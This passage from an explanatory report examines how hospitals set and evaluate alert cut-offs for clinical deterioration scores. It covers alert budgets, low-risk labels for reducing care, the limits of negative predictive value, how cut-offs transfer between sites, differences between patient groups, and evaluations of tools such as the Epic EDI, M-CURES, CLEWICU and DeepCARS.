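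*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that catching 90% of the time windows before a deterioration meant about 12 alerts for each true positive. Merging repeated alerts into episodes cut the number of alerts about tenfold. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports that silencing an ICU sepsis alert for four hours after it fired also substantially reduced repeat alerts. Because a patient could get much worse during the silence, a hospital could let a large further rise in the score trigger a new alert.

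Another approach is to wait for confirmation. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a model that alerts staff only after several hourly warnings within a set period. This raised specificity from 80% to 97% and lowered sensitivity from 93% to 88%. The reported PPV rose from 82% to 96%, but these figures imply that half the test patients had sepsis. If only 10% had it, the PPV would still rise from about 34% to 75%. Waiting delays alerts for fast-deteriorating patients, so this approach suits outcomes that develop over many hours better than sudden ones.

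Tiered alerts pair a lower cut-off with a milder response. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a score built at a hospital in Wigan, England. An amber alert at 50 can prompt closer monitoring, and a red alert at 80 is for emergency intervention. The developers rejected a cut-off of about 20, which would have matched the emergency level of NEWS2, because it would have caused too many false alerts.

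| Alert | Sensitivity, November 2024 to January 2025 | PPV, November 2024 to January 2025 | Sensitivity, evaluation extended to September 2025 | PPV, evaluation extended to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (80 or more) | 14% | 60% | 12% | 39% |
| Amber or red (50 or more) | 20% | 45% | 17% | 29% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% | 32% | 11% |

In the first three months, the new score produced roughly a fifth as many alerts as NEWS2 and detected about half as many deteriorations. The Wigan team calls the later performance consistent, and the score's PPV did stay higher than NEWS2's. But the PPV of a red alert fell from 60% to 39%, so staff who had learned to trust red alerts in January would have found them less reliable by September.

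The amber row also includes the red alerts, which makes the amber alerts look more accurate than they are. A rough calculation from the first three months suggests that only about 28% of the alerts between 50 and 80 were correct. That may be good enough for an extra set of observations, though the amber tier found few patients whom the red tier had missed. The Wigan team therefore recommends keeping NEWS2 alongside the new score. Staff would still receive all the NEWS2 alerts, so their workload would fall only if they responded less urgently to those that the new score did not support.

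Hospitals can also vary how a warning reaches people. *From compute to care* describes CHARTwatch, an early warning system for general medical patients. It pages the doctors and the charge nurse immediately when a patient becomes high-risk. Doctors can also see every patient's risk group, updated hourly, in the software they use to organise their teams. Charge nurses receive an email about all the patients twice a day. Staff can look at the display or the email when they have time, so information about lower-risk patients takes much less of their attention than a page would.

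### Does staffing decide whose risk counts?

An alert budget can seem unfair to patients. In the invented group of 1,000, the clinicians' preferred cut-off of 60 flags 100 patients. If the team can assess only 50, the budget raises the cut-off to 70. The 50 patients with scores in the sixties then miss an assessment that the clinicians consider worthwhile, and 15 of them deteriorate. Their risk would be the same in a hospital with more staff.

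However, keeping the cut-off at 60 would not get these patients seen, because the team would have 100 alerts and time for only 50 assessments. If it answered the alerts in no particular order, it would find about 23 of the patients who deteriorate, compared with 31 at a cut-off of 70. The staff shortage exists with or without a budget, and ignoring it leaves who gets assessed to chance.

The objection is a good reason not to present the higher cut-off as a medical judgement. The hospital should record that its clinicians wanted a cut-off of 60 but had enough staff only for 70, and that the higher cut-off misses 15 more deteriorating patients per 1,000. Managers can weigh that number against the cost of another nurse. If the record gives only the cut-off of 70, people may later assume that a score of 65 is safe.

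If each ward has its own limit on alerts, a patient with a score of 65 might also be assessed on a well-staffed ward but not on the ward next door. One response team with a shared cut-off would treat both patients alike, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the alerts. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* compared two ways of limiting alarms for nine symptoms to 10% of treatments. Giving each symptom an equal share produced alarms for all nine. Using a single risk cut-off of 41% raised the PPV for seven of them but produced no alarms for anxiety and nausea, which worsened least often. The total was the same both times, so the workload limit did not determine which patients went without an alarm. A hospital with one cut-off for all its wards should check whether any group of patients has almost no chance of reaching it.

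## Low-risk cut-offs and the decision to reduce care

A hospital with too few beds or staff can also look for patients who need less care than they are getting. Clinicians chose the high-risk cut-off for a different decision, so patients below it are not necessarily safe. At Michigan, 19% of the patients who stayed below 68.8 went on to deteriorate.

Mistakes at the high-risk and low-risk cut-offs also have different consequences. If a high-risk alert is wrong, a nurse or doctor spends some time assessing a patient who is fine. If the high-risk cut-off misses a patient, the ward's usual observations continue, so staff may still notice the deterioration. If the hospital acts on a wrong low-risk label, the patient loses some of those observations shortly before needing them.

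### A separate limit for moving a patient

Suppose clinicians are deciding whether to move a patient to lower-acuity care. Let p be the patient's risk of deteriorating. S is the gain from moving a patient who stays well, which is mostly a free bed for someone else. L is the extra harm if a patient deteriorates in the new setting instead of the present one. On average, the move is worthwhile when

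(1 − p) × S > p × L, or p < S / (S + L).

If clinicians judge L to be 19 times as large as S, they should move only patients with a risk below 5%. If they judge it to be 99 times as large, the limit is 1%. Neither S nor L appears in the formula for a high-risk alert, so the same team could reasonably choose to assess anyone above 20% and move only patients below 5%. A patient at 12% should then stay where they are without an assessment, because neither action is worthwhile.

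The patient who moves bears the risk, while most of the benefit goes to the patient who gets the bed. During a surge, the next patient may be very ill, so S rises and clinicians can justify a higher limit. The formula assumes that moving the patient doesn't change p, and this assumption is hard to check.

### Why a high NPV can be unimpressive

*An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* (Britsch, Britsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built on 9,786 ICU stays at a university hospital in Mannheim, Germany. Every 24 hours, the model estimates the patient's risk of dying in the ICU within 48 hours. For estimates below a cut-off of 2.1%, the negative predictive value (NPV) was 99.1%. But death within 48 hours followed only about 4.6% of the days in the test data, so calling every patient low-risk would have given an NPV of 95.4%.

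The reported percentages are precise enough to estimate the number of deaths in each of the model's three risk groups.

| Predicted risk | ICU days | Days followed by death within 48 hours (estimated) | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 2.1%) | 21,407 | 200 | 0.9% |
| Intermediate (2.1% to 20%) | 7,409 | 590 | 8% |
| High (above 20%) | 1,355 | 610 | 45% |

The risk of death was 0.9% on days labeled low-risk, compared with 4.6% overall. Yet about one in seven of the days that preceded a death had the label, which is not apparent from the NPV of 99.1%.

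When Britsch and colleagues applied the same cut-off to records from a Boston hospital, sensitivity fell from 86% to 77%, meaning the model labelled a much larger share of the days before a death as low-risk. The NPV was again 99.1% because deaths were rarer in Boston, so a team that monitored only the NPV would not have noticed the drop in sensitivity.

The next table shows the effect of prevalence for an invented score with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

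| Patients who deteriorate | NPV if everyone is called low-risk | NPV with the score | Deteriorating patients per 1,000 labelled low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 92.3% | 77 |
| 5% | 95% | 98.3% | 17 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.7% | 3 |

In every row, the score labels a fifth of the deteriorating patients as low-risk. At a prevalence of 1%, assigning that label by coin toss would still give an NPV of about 99%. An NPV is therefore informative only when reported with the baseline risk and the share of deteriorating patients labelled low-risk.

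### How many patients a safety claim needs

If nobody in a low-risk group deteriorated, the group may have been too small to reveal the risk. If the true risk is r, the chance that n patients all stay well is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than r, a team needs enough event-free patients to bring that chance down to 5%. That takes 59 patients for a risk of 5% and 299 for a risk of 1%. When no patient deteriorates, the 95% upper limit on the risk is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.

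Each deterioration raises the number required.

| Patients who deteriorated | Patients needed to support a risk of at most 5% | Patients needed to support a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The reconstructed Michigan group below 37.9 had about 50 patients, too few to support a 5% limit even if all of them had stayed well. A hospital aiming for a 1% limit should plan for more than 299 patients, because even if the true risk were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no deterioration among 299 would be only 22%.

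Thirty ICU days from one patient are much weaker evidence than one day from each of thirty patients, so the 21,407 low-risk days at Mannheim give less certainty than one day from each of 21,407 patients would.

### Patients were low-risk while they were receiving care

The main problem with low-risk labels is that the records come from patients who were getting oxygen, fluids, medication and regular checks. The records show how often patients deteriorated with that care, but the hospital wants to know how often they would deteriorate without some of it. A larger sample does not solve this problem.

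Suppose 100 patients are labeled low-risk and five of them deteriorate on the ward, for a negative predictive value (NPV) of 95%. Suppose also that nurses spotted early trouble in five others and treated it in time. Those five count as correct low-risk labels, and the records look the same as they would if the ward had prevented no deteriorations. If all 100 had gone to a setting where nobody spotted the trouble, ten would have deteriorated and the NPV would have been 90%.

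Kamran, Tang and colleagues faced this problem in *Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19* (2022) with M-CURES, the open-source score that Michigan researchers developed after the EDI study. Valley and Sjoding, the intensivists who helped choose the EDI cut-offs, co-wrote the paper. M-CURES uses nine variables, including age, respiratory rate and oxygen flow, and recalculates a patient's risk every four hours. The team trained it on 35,040 earlier admissions with respiratory distress and tested it on 9,291 COVID-19 admissions at Michigan and 12 other medical centres. Its AUROC at Michigan was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the EDI. Michigan Engineering reported this 21% advantage as a result from the 12 other centres, but Kamran and colleagues compared the two scores only at Michigan.

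One study averaged each patient's first 11 scores, covering about 48 hours, to find candidates for early discharge to a setting such as a field hospital. An average is less sensitive to one odd reading than the highest score, which the EDI study used. But a patient who is getting worse can have the same average as one who is recovering.

The team then chose a cut-off with a negative predictive value of at least 95%, so that no more than 5% of patients labelled low-risk would deteriorate later in their stay. They seem to have done this separately in each hospital's data. If so, the cut-offs reached 95% by design, and the team did not test whether a cut-off fixed in advance would do so in new patients. The article doesn't explain why 5% is an acceptable risk.

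At the best-performing hospital, M-CURES could correctly identify up to 41.6% of patients for early discharge, saving 5.2 bed-days for each. At an NPV of exactly 95%, 19 discharges would be correct for each wrong one, so the hospital would save about 99 bed-days for every patient who deteriorated after leaving. Clinicians can debate whether that trade-off is acceptable much more easily than they can debate an NPV.

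The bed-day estimate assumes that the patients labelled low-risk could leave safely at 48 hours, as Kamran and colleagues acknowledge. All of them had needed extra oxygen at some point, and some may have had other reasons to stay. In an accompanying editorial, *Predicting covid-19 outcomes*, Habib and Lo write that the model could identify 95% of low-risk patients, apparently confusing the NPV with the share of low-risk patients the model finds. They are right, though, that only a randomised trial can establish the clinical benefit.

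Researchers can get closer to the right question by following patients who have already left the ICU. A model built on AmsterdamUMCdb, a database of intensive care records from Amsterdam, estimates the risk of readmission or death after ICU discharge and has a cut-off of 6%. Using 6% as the limit for discharge would mean treating a readmission or death as about 16 times as bad as a freed bed is good. But the patients in such data left because intensivists judged them ready. Their outcomes are weak evidence about patients with equally low scores whom the intensivists kept, perhaps because of something the model could not take into account.

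The Mannheim model has the opposite weakness, because it counts patients as survivors if they leave the ICU and then die on a ward. This is a serious flaw in a tool that might support decisions about ICU discharge. Of the 9,786 stays, 1,528 ended in death in the ICU, while 2,684 patients died before leaving hospital, so in roughly 1,160 stays the patient left the ICU alive but died later in the same admission. Some of these patients may have moved to a ward for end-of-life care, but the model's NPV does not measure how many others left too early.

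A low risk of death doesn't mean that a patient can do without intensive care. A patient may be very likely to survive the next two days because a ventilator is breathing for them. For a step-down decision, the predicted outcome should include the need for treatments that the next ward cannot provide, as it does in M-CURES.

Until there is a trial, a hospital can calculate how much its records would have to understate the risk of moving patients to less intensive care for the move to be unacceptable. If patients labelled low-risk have a 2% risk on the ward and clinicians will accept 5%, the move remains acceptable unless it multiplies the risk by more than 2.5. If the risk on the ward is already 4%, an increase of just over a quarter makes the move unacceptable.

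### Low-risk levels in emergency departments

Hinson, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system*, studied a tool that clinicians used at five emergency departments in the Johns Hopkins system. It gave patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 a risk level from 1 to 10. Clinicians saw the level on the screen where they decided whether to admit a patient or send them home.

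A group of clinicians and technical staff set the boundaries between levels by consensus, using plots, calibration curves and tables of how often each outcome occurred. Levels 1 to 6 depended on the risk of needing inpatient care within 72 hours, and levels 8 to 10 on the risk of needing critical care within 24 hours. A patient could reach level 7 through either risk. Using two outcomes is sensible because a patient who is unlikely to need critical care may still be too ill to go home.

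Clinicians admitted 9.0% of low-risk patients (levels 1 to 3) before the tool and 12.6% after it became visible. The share of low-risk patients who returned to an emergency department within 72 hours barely changed, from 4.5% to 4.7%. There was no control group, and hospitals changed a great deal during the pandemic, so the tool may not have caused the rise in admissions. Still, these figures do not support the expectation that low-risk labels free beds.

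Unlike the M-CURES estimate, this study includes patients who went home. But clinicians chose which patients to send home, and would have discharged most of them without the tool. Hinson and colleagues also assumed that discharged patients with no recorded event had stayed well, so a patient who died at home or went to a hospital with unconnected records could count as a success.

### CLEWICU and the limits of its clearance

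CLEWICU is commercial software for critical care units. It has one model to identify patients who may soon need drugs to support their circulation and another, CLEWLR, to identify patients at low risk of deterioration. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared CLEWICU in January 2021, and the *Indications for Use* for that version already included "identifying patients at low risk for deterioration".

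CLEWLR had to reach a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 25%, according to the document that the FDA (2024) published with a later clearance. In this model a "positive" appears to be a low-risk patient, which reverses the usual meaning of both measures. A sensitivity of 25% means that the software gives the low-risk label to a quarter of the patients who will stay stable. A specificity of 90% means that it wrongly gives that label to 10% of those who will deteriorate.

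| Data | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| WakeMed, 2021 clearance | 21.4% | 95.7% |
| University of Massachusetts, 2024 clearance | 47% | 90.5% |
| MIMIC-III, 2024 clearance | 35.5% | 90% |

The 2024 document describes the targets as unchanged since the first version, but the 2021 figure of 21.4% was below the 25% target. The shortfall makes the label less useful but not less safe, because the software identified fewer stable patients.

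Neither document gives the risk of deterioration among patients labelled low-risk. If 5% of all patients were about to deteriorate, that risk would be about 2.1% under the minimum targets and between 1.1% and 1.5% under the results in the table. The predictions cover only the next eight hours, but a patient who leaves the ICU needs to stay well for much longer.

The 2021 summary, which Innolitics reprints, calls the performance acceptable partly because the software is for "an already closely monitored population". That reasoning holds while the patient stays in the unit and a nurse can correct a mistaken label within minutes, but not once a hospital uses the label to end the close monitoring. Boyle (2021), in *Clew Medical receives FDA clearance for ICU device that predicts hemodynamic instability*, reported that the risk levels were meant "to enable optimization of ICU resources". The clearance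 allows some of this, such as deciding which patients a doctor sees first. But the FDA document rules out therapeutic decisions based solely on the predictions, and the tests it describes did not examine transfers.

The four tools with published details differ in almost everything that matters for a low-risk cut-off.

| Tool | Who set the low-risk cut-off | Criterion | Outcome and period | Result in use |
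|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CURES | Research team | NPV of at least 95% | Death or major support for breathing or circulation, rest of stay | Not used in the study |
| Mannheim model | Research team, by formula | Highest Youden's index | Death in the ICU, 48 hours | Not used in the study |
| Johns Hopkins tool | Clinicians and technical staff | Consensus based on observed risk | Need for inpatient care, 72 hours | Low-risk admissions rose from 9.0% to 12.6%, no control group |
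| CLEWICU | Manufacturer | Specificity of 90%, sensitivity of 25% | Deterioration, 8 hours | Clearance documents report tests on past records only |

The Mannheim rule is the hardest of these criteria to defend for reducing care because it uses Youden's index, which does not account for what happens to a patient who leaves the ICU too soon. The M-CURES criterion at least specifies a risk that clinicians can accept or reject.

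### Patients between the two cut-offs

The intermediate group's level of risk can vary. With the EDI, patients between the cut-offs had about the same risk as everyone else, but at Mannheim the intermediate group had an 8% risk of death within 48 hours, nearly twice the average. Calling both groups "medium risk" would hide this difference, so a hospital should show staff the observed risk alongside the group's name.

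Most patients who score between the two cut-offs should, by default, continue their present care. A hospital might replace the two cut-offs with one to avoid having a large middle group, but it would then have to assess or move many patients for whom neither is worthwhile. To reduce the size of the group, it needs a better score or more information about each patient.

Some of that information comes with time. At Mannheim, 32% of patients changed risk group during their ICU stay, so a second score the next day may be enough to decide. A clinician can also examine the patient, repeat a blood test or see how the patient copes with less oxygen. With the Mannheim cut-offs, a ten-bed ICU would have two or three intermediate patients a day, few enough for a doctor to look at each one.

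In a busy emergency department, that may be impossible. Levels 4 to 6 of the Johns Hopkins tool covered 44% of visits after it became visible, and clinicians admitted 45% of those patients. When clinicians admit about half of a group, placing a patient in that group cannot settle whether to admit them, though a tool can save clinicians some time on the clearer cases at either end.

### A review or a transfer

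A low-risk label could start a transfer automatically, or it could prompt a clinician to consider one. An automatic transfer is faster, which helps when patients are waiting for beds, and it doesn't depend on which doctor is on duty. But the label would then have to be safe to act on without a clinician's review, and there is no evidence of that for any of the four tools.

A wrong low-risk label does much less harm if someone reviews it before the patient is moved. Suppose 100 patients have the label and five of them will deteriorate. If reviewers keep three of those five, along with 15 patients who would have been fine, 82 patients move and two of them deteriorate. The risk among those who move falls from 5% to 2.4%, but 15 beds stay occupied by patients who could have moved safely. A hospital that plans a careful review can therefore use a looser cut-off than one that plans automatic transfers.

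The Johns Hopkins figures are weak evidence that clinicians notice things a score does not capture. After the tool became visible, they admitted 497 patients at levels 1 to 3, and 17 of them (3.4%) needed to be moved up to the ICU within 24 hours. That is close to the 3.9% among admitted patients at levels 7 and 8. Before then, the rates were 1.4% and 5.9%, so the later similarity may be partly due to chance.

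A review can also fail if doctors approve every label without looking closely, which makes the transfer effectively automatic, or if they keep nearly every patient where they are, which frees almost no beds. Hospitals could detect either problem by recording how often reviewers disagree with the label and what happens to the patients afterwards.

Where possible, staff should reduce care in reversible steps, such as checking a patient less often before moving them. The score may become less reliable after a move, because M-CURES and the EDI both depend on measurements that a field hospital may take less often or not at all. Before the patient leaves, the two teams should agree on how often to check the patient and which findings would require the patient's return.

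## Whether a cut-off holds elsewhere and helps patients

A hospital without its own validation data may want to borrow a published cut-off, such as the EDI score of 68.8 that the Michigan intensivists chose. The number of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate will depend on whom the hospital admits, and any benefit to them will depend on what staff do after the alert.

### The same cut-off on general wards

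The outcome occurred in 26% of the COVID-19 stays at Michigan and in 4.2% of the general-ward stays without COVID-19 that Cummings and colleagues studied at the same hospital. In the next table, the sensitivity (39%) and specificity (95%) of the 68.8 cut-off stay the same and only the outcome rate changes.

| Per 1,000 stays | COVID-19 patients (26%) | General wards (4.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 263 | 42 |
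| Flagged, deteriorated | 102 | 16 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 36 | 46 |
| PPV | 74% | 26% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Risk among unflagged patients | 19% | 2.7% |

On general wards, about three in four alerts would be false. A clinician who accepts two unneeded assessments for each patient found has a threshold probability of 33%, and so would want the alert for COVID-19 patients but not on general wards.

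The sensitivity and specificity would probably change too. COVID-19 often lowers a patient's oxygen level, which is a direct input to the EDI, while a patient with internal bleeding may show different signs of deterioration. The 26% PPV reflects only the change in prevalence, so it is not a forecast for any particular ward.

### Reading the published EDI cut-offs

Patel and colleagues list the reported accuracy of the EDI at four cut-offs. Two of them come from Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), who compared six early warning scores at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The fifth column of this table gives the outcome rate calculated from the reported sensitivity, specificity and PPV. The last column gives the rate per stay from the same review.

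| Hospitals | Cut-off | Sensitivity and specificity | PPV | Implied outcome rate | Reported share of stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale New Haven | 41 | 50%, 91% | 6% | 1.1% | 1.3% to 5.5% (ICU transfer only) |
| Yale New Haven | 54 | 24%, 98% | 14% | 1.3% | 1.3% to 5.5% (ICU transfer only) |
| University of California, San Diego | 60 | 30%, 92% | 16% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Michigan, COVID-19 | 69 | 39%, 80% | 74% | 59% | 26.3% |

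The last two columns differ in every row. At Yale and San Diego, the implied rate is lower than the share of stays with the outcome, probably because the researchers calculated these accuracy figures from individual scores or time windows rather than whole stays.

The Michigan row contains an error. With a specificity of 80% and an outcome rate of 26%, the PPV would be 41%, not 74%. The counts reconstructed from the Michigan percentages give a specificity of 95%, which fits. They also give an NPV of 81%, so the 80% may be a predictive value entered in the wrong column. Patel and colleagues use the 80% to calculate the positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by 1 minus specificity), which measures how much an alert raises the odds of deterioration. They report a ratio of 1.95, the lowest of the four, but the corrected value is about 8.

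Much of the difference between the published PPVs of 6% at a cut-off of 41 and 74% at 69 comes from prevalence and the counting method. Sensitivity also doesn't depend on the cut-off alone. It was 39% at a cut-off of 68.8 in Michigan's COVID-19 patients but only 24% at Yale, even though Yale's much lower cut-off of 54 should have caught more patients.

The EDI's ability to rank patients also varies between hospitals, even within one health system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the seven Yale hospitals. In their pooled analysis, Patel and colleagues attribute about 97% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. They recommend that hospitals validate the score locally before using it.

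Checking a borrowed cut-off locally requires many patients. If the PPV is around 26%, a hospital needs about 300 flagged patients to estimate it to within five percentage points. At the flagging rate in the general-ward example, that is about 4,700 stays, or roughly three months of data at a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year. A small rural hospital might need years, and would do better to pool its records with those of similar hospitals than to rely on a figure from an academic centre.

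### Different error rates for different groups of patients

Byrd and colleagues' validation used data from eight Midwestern hospitals, including academic, community, urban and rural ones. Between January and May 2021, 10.3% of stays included ventilation, ICU transfer or death. The AUROC was 0.685 by stay. The average PPV across all levels of sensitivity was 0.248, lower than the 0.274 on Michigan's general wards, even though deterioration was more than twice as common at the eight hospitals, which should have raised PPV.

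Byrd and colleagues also compared demographic groups. Their measures of bias were 14% worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native and 19% worse for those who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. A ward can't tell from either percentage whether these patients would receive more false alerts or have more deteriorations missed, and these problems have different remedies. The result for the second group is also hard to interpret because people may decline to answer for many reasons.

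A single cut-off can affect two groups differently even if the score works equally well in both. In a hypothetical example, the cut-off has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged, deteriorated | 40 | 16 |
| Missed | 60 | 24 |
| False alerts | 45 | 48 |
| PPV | 47% | 25% |

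The cut-off misses 60% of the patients who deteriorate in each group, but an alert for a patient in group B is much more likely to be false. The hospital could raise group B's PPV with a higher cut-off, but would then miss more of the patients in that group who deteriorate. When the groups' outcome rates differ, no choice of cut-offs can make sensitivity, specificity and PPV all equal unless the score is perfect.

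A hospital can use the threshold probability to decide which difference between groups matters. If an unneeded assessment does the same harm in both groups, and a needed one does the same good, a patient with a 20% risk should get the same response in either group. The hospital should therefore check whether patients who score close to the cut-off have about the same observed risk in each group. If they do, the different PPVs reflect different rates of illness. If they don't, the same score corresponds to different risks. For example, patients who score 60 might have a 20% risk in one group and a 10% risk in the other.

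The EDI's inputs could produce such a gap. One input, the Glasgow Coma Scale, depends partly on how a patient speaks, so a nurse who doesn't share the patient's language might record a lower value, which would raise the patient's EDI. Better interpreting would address the cause, unlike a separate cut-off for those patients.

### Mortality before and after an alert

An alert that is accurate in a new hospital may still not help patients. The largest test of an EDI alert took place at RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey. Becker's Hospital Review reports that an interdisciplinary committee began validating the score at the system's main hospital in February 2023. The committee checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients. After adjusting for oversensitivity, it set the bands at green up to 30, yellow up to 59 and red from 60. It also decided to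 send alerts to the rapid response team rather than the patient's doctor or nurse.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rapid response team receives no red alert if the patient is already getting ICU-level care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. A hospital that copied the cut-off of 60 without these exceptions would send its team more alerts than RWJBarnabas did.

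According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but ICU transfers did not rise significantly.

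The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so part of the drop in deaths reflects differences between the earlier and later patients. An 18% reduction in odds would lower mortality from the original 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients. That would be an excellent result for an alert, but it seems too large to come from the extra visits alone. There were about 12 more activations and about three fewer deaths per 100 stays, so roughly one in four extra visits would have had to save a life. Some of the difference could come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, and some from changes unrelated to the alert.

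In a before-and-after study, the programme's apparent effect includes the effects of everything else that changed over the same period, such as staffing, treatments or the mix of patients. Risk adjustment removes only differences that the records capture. Using a score to select the patients can also bias the comparison. If trained staff start recording vital signs more often, they will catch more brief abnormal readings, and patients who are less ill will cross the cut-off of 60. Mortality among "high-risk" patients would then fall even if nobody's outcome had changed.

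Patients whose scores peak just below the cut-off can help show whether the alert reduced deaths. Staff training and general improvements in care would affect a patient who peaks at 57, but the red alert would not. If deaths fell among patients who peaked above 60 and stayed the same among those who peaked between 55 and 59, the alert would be a more likely cause than a general improvement.

Kaiser Permanente's evaluation in Northern California had a stronger comparison. Its Advance Alert Monitor went live at 21 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019 (Medical Xpress, 2020). Some hospitals had the system while others did not yet, so a change that affected all of them at once would not look like an effect of the alert. The researchers compared 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold with 28,462 who would have triggered an alert if the system had been running.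 The adjusted risk of dying within 30 days of the alert was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), according to *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Counting deaths for 30 days prevents a hospital from improving its figures by discharging dying patients sooner.

### One cut-off at three Korean hospitals

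Three South Korean hospitals had no rapid response team when they introduced DeepCARS, software that uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest on a ward within 24 hours. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compares 70,933 admissions before the software was introduced with 93,828 afterwards. At least four of the nine authors work for VUNO, which makes the software.

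All three hospitals used a cut-off of 90. The researchers took it from earlier studies because it corresponds roughly to a NEWS of 5 or more, a level at which many hospitals already escalate care. Nurses and doctors saw the alert next to the patient's vital signs and had no protocol for responding to it. The hospitals added no staff.

After adjustment, ward cardiac arrests were 21% less common (95% confidence interval 4% to 35%) and in-hospital deaths were 15% less common (10% to 21%). If the alert caused these changes, a shared cut-off can help hospitals that have not tuned it or set up a team to respond to alerts.

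The details give some reason for doubt. There were 102 arrests in the first period and 108 in the second, but admissions also rose, so the rate fell by about one arrest for every 3,500 admissions. Arrests that ended in death or severe disability were equally common in both periods, at about nine per 10,000 admissions. The whole reduction was in arrests with a good neurological outcome, which fell from 39 to 23. These counts are not adjusted for the later patients being slightly older and sicker. Even so, preventing arrests that patients would have survived in good condition cannot explain a fall in deaths.

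Among patients with sepsis, mortality also fell by more than arrests did. It fell by 3.2 percentage points, from 9.8% to 6.7%, while arrests fell by only 0.6 points. The alert may have saved lives in ways besides preventing arrests, such as by prompting earlier antibiotics, but antibiotics came only 2.6 hours sooner after an alert, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues did not adjust their main analysis for calendar year, because the two groups overlapped only briefly. When they matched patients from the same hospital and year, the result for arrests was too imprecise to show a benefit, but deaths were still 29% lower. General improvement over time is therefore a less likely explanation for the drop in deaths, though unrecorded differences between the groups could still explain it.

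### Comparing patients treated at the same time

Because Stanford's alert fired at an EDI of 65, Gallo and colleagues could estimate its effect without relying on earlier patients for comparison. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change in outcomes at the cut-off. A patient whose score reaches 65.1 is almost as ill as one whose score reaches only 64.9, and both are on the same wards with the same staff, but only the first triggers an alert. If patients just above 65 do markedly better than those just below it, the alert is the most likely reason.

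HealthITAnalytics' *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk* describes a study of 9,938 patients on four internal medicine units between January 2021 and November 2022. It reports that the rate of care escalations (rapid response activation, ICU transfer or cardiac arrest) was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients at the cut-off.

Stanford counted a rapid response activation as a bad outcome because it wanted its nurses and doctors to deal with the problem before anyone needed the team, while RWJBarnabas used more activations to bring its mortality down. Both choices fit the programmes. But if Stanford's alert only replaced some calls to the team with conversations on the ward, its count of bad outcomes would fall without patients being any better off. Counting only deaths or cardiac arrests would be a safer measure, but these are rarer, so a study would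 need many more patients.

The design measures the alert's benefit only for patients close to the cut-off of 65, which is the most useful place to measure it when choosing a cut-off. If the alert helps patients at 65, it would probably also help those at 64, so a clear benefit at 65 is a reason to lower the cut-off until the benefit no longer justifies the extra work. Finding no benefit at 65 would be a reason to raise it, even if the alert helped patients at 80.

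Randomised trials give mixed results. Researchers tested CONCERN, an early warning system that analyses patterns in nurses' notes and observations, by randomly assigning 74 hospital units in two health systems to use it or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, across about 60,000 admissions. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients, or a relative reduction of 42%, which is far larger than the reductions at Kaiser or in Korea. Randomising whole units stops staff from applying what they learn from the alerts to patients in the comparison group, but with only 74 units, chance differences between them could have affected the result.

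In a JournalFeed commentary on the trial, Liu advises hospitals to expand ICU capacity before adopting such a system. The RWJBarnabas result makes that seem less urgent for the EDI. However, RWJBarnabas hospitals may have had spare capacity in their rapid response teams, and another health system might have to send the same patients to an ICU.

An earlier trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, randomised 571 patients on eight medical units to have their alerts either sent to the rapid response team or hidden. ICU transfer rates were almost the same in the two groups (17.8% and 18.2%). If the groups were of equal size, the trial could have missed a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction, so it doesn't show that the alerts had no effect. Kim and colleagues also mention a large randomised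 trial in which an AI system with an AUROC above 0.85 did not improve patients' outcomes.

### The cut-off and the team that answers it

All of these studies compare having a whole programme, or an alert, with not having one. None compares one cut-off with another, and other parts of a programme can affect patients at least as much as the score. The RWJBarnabas researchers attribute the lower mortality to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the health record and notifications to the response team. At Kaiser, specially trained nurses at a central site reviewed the records of flagged patients and passed their findings to the hospitals' response teams. Kim and colleagues note that Kaiser also greatly increased those teams' staffing.

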